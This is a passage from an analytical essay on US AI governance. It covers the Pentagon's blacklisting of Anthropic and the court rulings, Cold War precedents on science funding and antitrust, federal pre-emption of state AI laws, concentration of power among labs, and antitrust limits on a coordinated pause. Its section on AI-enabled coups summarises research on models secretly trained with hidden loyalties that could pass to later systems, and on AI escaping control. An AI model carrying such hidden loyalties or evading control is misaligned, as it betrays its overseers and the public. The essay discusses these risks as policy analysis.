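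Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the verbs around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", showed that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive acts, and that a company openly enforcing its contract was not committing such an act. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The courts disagree more directly about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI. The government had argued before Lin that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment until it refused the clause. Lin answered that the limits had also been in place for two years, and that nobody recorded any supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael gives both reasons in his memorandum. He objects to Anthropic's terms, but also says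 the risk rose further when the company began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which makes it hard to conclude that speech played no part.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It complained that Hegseth had claimed urgency "in a single conclusory sentence", and that an American company had received less protection than suspected foreign terrorist groups get, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November.

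### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces fight, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president but have no vote on who runs Anthropic. If each supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, a commander might not know during an operation which tools would work. Michael said Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call and ask for an exception in real time. The D.C. Circuit's majority took this worry seriously. According to Reuters, it wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

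Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute puts the argument more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that judges should review national security claims and that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. But he objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting. A company that declines to sell a product for one purpose has no veto over the military if other companies will sell it. The Pentagon's argument justifies ending the contract, and possibly barring Claude from weapons systems that other contractors build, but not forbidding those contractors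 to use Claude in unrelated work.

The argument also equates the executive with the whole elected government. Where Congress has passed no law on AI surveillance, the executive's own lawyers largely decide what "all lawful uses" covers, so the limit comes less from voters than the phrase suggests. Congress has a better claim than either Hegseth or Amodei to decide whether the military may use AI to watch Americans.

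In Friedberg's account, the United States avoided becoming a garrison state during the Cold War partly by buying from companies that chose to work for it. CCIA expects the D.C. Circuit's ruling to create uncertainty for technology firms that want military work. CCIA has an interest in saying so, but a firm does have a reason to avoid military work if it could lose far more than a contract by disagreeing with the Pentagon.

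### The blacklisting against Rossiter's list

Rossiter's conditions are a fair test here, even though he was thinking of wars and rebellions and blacklisting one company is a much smaller step. The government used powers that Congress had granted for national security, and it claimed urgency to skip the usual notice.

The Pentagon had a reason to stop relying on a supplier it no longer trusted. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the department will keep needing new versions of Claude, which Anthropic trains and could alter. Government lawyers told Judge Lin that AI models are too large and "opaque" to check like ordinary hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. But every supplier's models have this problem, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than others. Agencies also kept discussing work with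 Anthropic on Mythos. This suggests that officials wanted to replace Claude, but not that national security required blacklisting Anthropic.

Hegseth's measure clearly fails Rossiter's condition on who may begin the use of emergency powers. Hegseth was a party to the dispute and also decided that it had created a national security risk. Congress had set conditions for using the 2010 law, including consultation with officials and a written finding, but he announced the result before meeting them. Congress received letters after he had decided.

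Hegseth called his decision "final", and the letter to Anthropic took effect immediately and permanently. The ban would continue after the six months allowed for removing Claude. Because Trump declared no national emergency, the ban did not need the yearly renewal that the National Emergencies Act requires.

**A basis in law.** The contractor ban had no legal basis, and the first designation broke the law that Hegseth cited. The second designation is lawful unless the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court disagrees.

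The 2010 law requires a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth stated this in his letter, but Lin found nothing in the record about what alternatives the Pentagon had considered. The Pentagon could have ended its own contract or excluded Claude only from particular systems. The D.C. Circuit accepted that a "clean break" avoided the delay of examining every contractor's use of Claude. That is a reasonable argument about convenience, but Rossiter's test was whether a measure went further than the crisis absolutely required.

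By June the Pentagon had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to other suppliers, and it set September 29 as the deadline for removing the rest. Even if Anthropic wins every appeal, no court will make the military switch back. Before Lin's injunction, more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and those doubts may persist even if a court cancels the label.

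The blacklisting does best on **answerability**. Named officials signed the documents, the government filed its whole record publicly, and two courts examined it. Lin could establish that the Pentagon's main fear, that Anthropic might switch Claude off mid-operation, was mistaken. The company cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and officials could have learned this in February by asking. The D.C. Circuit held that any failure to give notice did no harm, because Anthropic could respond afterwards and Hegseth considered its response before rejecting it on June 3. But he had already announced a final decision, which made him less likely to correct a mistake.

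Hegseth can lift the second designation but has so far refused. It remained in place after Lutnick claimed the dispute was over. The courts could still end it, though the D.C. Circuit has shown the Pentagon considerable deference on national security. Congress could narrow the 2018 law by adding the word "adversary" from the 2010 law, but Trump could veto the change.

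## Does the race put power in too few hands?

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was a separate company, and the Pentagon could quickly find another supplier because Anthropic had competitors. If one project had held all the country's most advanced AI, neither side could have done so. Having several leading firms gives a democracy some division of power, much of which it would lose by merging them into a state project. Americans fought over a similar question after the Second World War, when they had to decide who would control taxpayer-funded science.

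### Kilgore against Bush

During World War II the federal government paid for far more research than ever before, and most of the money for industry went to large companies. A 1946 report to the Senate found that 68 corporations had received two-thirds of the value of federal research contracts with industry, and ten of them nearly two-fifths. The contractors usually kept the patents.

Senator Harley Kilgore, a Democrat from West Virginia, thought this amounted to financing monopolies. In a series of bills from 1942 on, he proposed a federal science agency whose head would answer to the president and whose advisers would include people from labor and small business. The government would own the patents on research it paid for and license them widely.

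Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, feared political control of science. In *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945), he proposed a foundation run by part-time members from outside the government, who would choose the foundation's director. Contractors would normally keep their patents, and the government could use the inventions for free.

In 1947 Congress passed a bill close to Bush's plan. President Truman vetoed it because it would have let private citizens spend large public funds, which he thought implied "a distinct lack of faith in the democratic process". The 1950 law that created the National Science Foundation let the president appoint its director and board but did not adopt Kilgore's rule on patents.

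Kilgore's side won the argument over who should be in charge of the new foundation, but democratic control of that one agency meant little because most of the money went through others. While Congress argued, the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission became the main sponsors of research. The foundation had only $3.5 million to spend in its first full year, and military contractors generally kept their patents.

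### The telephone monopoly and national security

In January 1949 the Justice Department brought an antitrust case against AT&T. The company ran most of the country's telephone service, owned the research center Bell Labs, and bought nearly all its equipment from its subsidiary, Western Electric. The government wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split the subsidiary into three competing firms.

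AT&T was also a major military contractor. It developed the Nike antiaircraft missile and ran the Sandia laboratory, which engineered nuclear weapons. In a July 1953 letter, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson urged the attorney general not to break up the company, because its work was vital to national defense. A House investigation later found that AT&T had supplied the draft.

The January 1956 settlement let AT&T remain one company. In return, AT&T had to license its existing patents to almost any American company without royalties. It also had to stay out of most businesses other than telephone service and government work.

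In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), the economists Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer measured how the licensing affected later patents. The settlement freed 7,820 patents, about 1.3 percent of American patents then in force. The economists compared how often other companies' new patents cited these and a matched group from the same year and technical field that inventors had cited equally often before the lawsuit. Over the first five years, citations to AT&T's patents rose by about 17 percent relative to the matched group, mostly because of young and small companies.

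They found no such increase in telephone equipment. Rivals could now use AT&T's inventions but had almost no customers, because AT&T still bought from Western Electric. Citations are an imperfect measure of innovation, and the study cannot show what a breakup would have done. But it suggests that sharing technology does little for competition while one company controls the market around it. A dominant AI lab that had to share its models might likewise keep its position if it controlled the data centers its competitors needed.

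The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. The Pentagon again objected, and in 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted the case dropped because the military relied on a unified network. The antitrust division went ahead, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984. Bell Labs' basic research later shrank, which was a loss, but the United States did not fall behind the Soviet Union in communications. The Pentagon had good reason to care about its supplier, but it was a poor judge of how much competition the country could safely allow.

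### Regulation as a handicap

Technology companies have used a similar argument against antitrust action since China replaced the Soviet Union as the main rival. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, studies how the race became an argument against regulation in general. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, from August 2025, he names the idea the "Regulation Sacrifice": a country should put off safety rules until it has won. He thinks this makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

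1. **Durable lead.** A burst of speed produces an advantage that lasts.
2. **Low drag.** Removing rules makes development much faster.
3. **Net benefit.** Being first adds more to security than careless deployment takes away.

Abiri rejects all three. He points out that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one in a popular ranking of chatbots shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. But such percentages are a poor measure of how far ahead in time the American model is. Against the second assumption, he relies partly on studies of environmental regulation, which generally find small effects on competitiveness. These studies are reasonable evidence about a duty to publish a safety plan, but weaker evidence about a rule that keeps a lab from training its next model, which could cause a much longer delay.

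The companies used this argument in their advice on the *AI Action Plan*, submitted in March 2025. OpenAI warned that state rules could weaken the economy and "undermine" national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted officials to remove barriers to rapid deployment but also to develop the ability to test powerful models quickly. Amazon favored "technological dynamism and open markets".

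Abiri finds a narrower version of the same reasoning in China, whose 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a draft requirement for blanket licensing but kept security assessments and political controls on content. Each government can then cite the other's leniency to justify its own.

Von Thun and Stienon see the same risk in public spending. They argue that a government may strengthen corporate control over technology the public needs if it supports its AI industry without conditions. They want industrial policy to include "democratic economic governance". Kilgore similarly believes that public money should buy some public control.

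### Overriding the states

State legislatures are a check on both the White House and the labs because neither controls them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Five months later President Trump tried to achieve part of the same result by executive order. He argued in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) that to win, American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." He told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some of the remaining federal broadband money from states that had them. Other agencies had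 to consider giving certain grants only to states that promised not to enforce such laws while receiving the money.

A president cannot repeal a state law, and Trump did not claim to in his order. He asked for legislation that would, and suggested that it exempt state laws on child safety, most data center rules, and states' own AI purchases. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission went further and proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

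Colorado passed a law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems, and both the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker one based mainly on notices to consumers. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Colorado politicians had doubts about the original law from the start. Connecticut, by contrast, passed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the industry asked for a veto.

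By the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced in July, it would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft behind it. In November, one of the bill's two sponsors, Democrat Lori Trahan, outlined a change to "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws survive. She had not released the full text, and Democrats take control of the House in January.

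The companies' complaint has some merit. A firm that operates nationally may have to follow conflicting definitions and rules, and a large company can afford more lawyers than a small one. Matt Schruers of the trade association CCIA warned at a debate in December that small businesses might withdraw from some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). State rules could then increase the concentration that their supporters oppose. But the argument is weak against laws that bind only developers of the largest models, such as California's 2025 law on frontier AI. CCIA also estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

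Congress may lawfully replace state laws with a national one, and voters can judge a public statute. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, accepts a federal role in catastrophic risks but wants states to keep their power over fraud and children's safety. He objected to the three-year limit, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Trump's order is harder to defend because he threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of funding to get a result close to one the Senate had rejected almost unanimously.

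### How few hands?

The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, roughly 70 times the annual budget of the National Science Foundation. Three of them, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, had more than 60 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure in late 2025, by Synergy Research Group's estimate. In Kilgore's time the government paid for much of the country's most advanced research and could attach conditions to the money, but AI companies raise most of their money from investors and customers.

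The labs are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after that company's reorganization in October 2025. Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic, a competitor, according to court filings from earlier that year. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports that even Amodei is uneasy about the concentration of power in the industry, which he believes happened "overnight" and by accident.

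Much of this concentration would have happened without a race against China, because training a frontier model requires an enormous data center before the model earns anything. Splitting one lab into ten would probably produce ten companies that could not afford to compete. Regulators may also prefer a small industry, because it is practical to place outside evaluators inside five labs but not five hundred.

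But a few companies can also bargain with officials more easily, as the leading labs did when they saw the government's unpublished testing framework before smaller developers did. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* warns that strict rules could entrench Anthropic and weaken its competitors. That danger depends on how a rule is written. A costly license required of every developer would protect the largest ones, but a rule that applies only above a compute threshold spares small developers.

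Open-weight models are a partial remedy, because nobody needs a lab's permission to run them, but a few companies own most of the chips.

### Ruling without other people's help

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a few people could seize a democracy from within if AI could replace the soldiers, officials and technicians who might refuse to help with a coup. This would be worse than market power, which democracies have often lived with.

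Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could put power in too few hands. A head of state could order military AI systems to obey him personally, even when he breaks the law. A senior figure at a lab could secretly train a model to serve his interests. Because AI increasingly helps build its successors, the hidden loyalty might pass to later models and to the government systems that use them. Finally, the leaders of a project could keep its best model to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else had only weaker ones.

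The danger from a president is closer than the danger from the head of a lab. A president already commands an army and needs only to replace some of its people, whereas the head of a lab would have to acquire military force and hide the plot from the lab's own researchers and outside testers. Armed forces still depend on people for nearly everything, so a coup of this kind is not possible yet. But the safeguards that the three propose, such as audits for hidden loyalties and military systems that refuse illegal orders, would be much harder to introduce once somebody had an interest in blocking them.

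Having several labs gives some protection, because one lab's experts can examine another's models and no single group has the only powerful system. But each additional lab is another place where somebody could try to seize power. The protection is strongest when the labs are close in ability. If one lab won the race by a wide margin, the protection would disappear even if the others stayed in business.

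### One project or several?

Supporters of a Manhattan Project for AI would put the country's best researchers and chips in a single project. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson say it is very unclear whether centralizing would be good, but their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it concentrates power.

The first argument for a single project is that it would be safer. American labs would no longer race each other, and fewer projects would mean fewer chances for somebody to build an AI that escapes control. Hadshar and Davidson reply that regulation could also restrain several labs, and that competitors have reasons to expose each other's failures and publish safety research.

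A single project might also be more secure, since it would have fewer systems to protect and government help in protecting them. But it would be a more valuable target, so China might try harder and earlier to steal from it. A very large project could also have more employees and buildings to guard than several small ones.

They also doubt that a merger would lengthen the lead much. Pooling compute should speed up research, but bureaucracy could slow it down, and China might merge its own labs in response. The table estimates the effect of pooling with Parrack's rough rule that research speed grows with the square root of compute. It assumes three American labs of equal size and uses his compute figures.

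| Arrangement | American project's compute relative to its largest Chinese rival's | American research speed relative to that rival's |
|---|---|---|
| Labs stay separate in both countries | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| The three American labs merge | 10.5 | 3.2 |
| They merge and China pools all its compute | 6.75 | 2.6 |

On these figures, American research would be more than a third faster even if China responded, a larger benefit than Hadshar and Davidson expect. But the calculation leaves out the effects of bureaucracy and of no longer having three labs try different ideas. It also assumes that China does not steal the results, and theft would cancel much of the gain.

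The effect on power is easier to predict. Customers would have no other supplier, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to find a hidden loyalty. The project would also be closer to the president, who has limited time for AI companies and would give one project much more attention than each of several. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that the government could build in checks, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But a company that faces competition has to serve its customers to survive, whereas a state project would share its models only as long as its leaders chose to. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop such a powerful project from ignoring the rules.

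Under the simple formula introduced earlier, with its first set of invented numbers, a merger that raised the chance of leading from 0.7 to 0.8 would be worthwhile only if the chance of staying a democracy, which was 0.9 before the merger, remained above about 0.76. Someone who thinks that China is about to catch up, and that Congress could supervise a single project well, might accept that risk. The American lead in compute makes the first hard to believe at present, and the administration's refusal to publish its testing framework counts against the second.

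*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) instead favors spreading data centers and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and letting many parties keep access to frontier AI. A project run jointly by several governments would be a compromise, since each could watch the others. Forethought explores that idea in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), but its researchers regard most of the work as unfinished and do not plan to continue it.

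### May competitors agree to slow down?

Amodei's plan for pacing keeps the labs separate but needs them to cooperate, which antitrust law may forbid. In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why Anthropic's lawyers might advise against it. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without hearing any justification, and a joint pause looks very much like that kind of deal.

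A safety motive might not protect the labs from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding endangered public safety, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court could decide that AI is different because its dangers fall on people who aren't the labs' customers, but the labs would risk years of litigation and triple damages by testing that argument.

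The legal risk of a pause depends on how labs arrange it. Under a scheme that Felstead takes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a lab whose model fails a safety test pauses work on it, other labs pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the model meets a safety standard. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but the labs have little reason to trust each other. If they sign a contract with inspections and penalties, the pause is more likely to hold, but the contract is evidence against them. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall somewhere in between.

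On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs do not allege that the safety fears are fake, and they rely on executives' public statements because they have no leaked emails. Amodei wrote that some conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and a colleague confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks.

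Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant that no lab would lose out by being careful, but an antitrust lawyer could read the same words as a promise that the leading labs would keep their positions. Companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Felstead also opposes a general exemption, although he thinks a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure the industry could take.

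Some options are narrower than an antitrust waiver. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller believes that labs already have more room to work together on safety than the argument over a waiver suggests. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue new guidelines on when they would weigh a pause on its merits, though these would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute requiring labs to stop at certain danger levels, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy.

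The Defense Production Act offers another model. One section lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defense and gives participants a legal defense against antitrust claims. Antitrust officials must approve and monitor the agreements, which expire unless the government renews them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this section in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. An agreement to slow AI may or may not qualify, but Congress could copy the procedure.

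The government could also ask for something in return, as the Justice Department did when it let AT&T avoid a breakup. It could require labs that want protection to publish their agreement and share their safety methods with smaller developers. The agreement should bind only frontier labs, so that others remain free to catch up. If the leading labs insisted on slowing down smaller competitors too, it would be much easier to believe that they were trying to shield themselves from competition.
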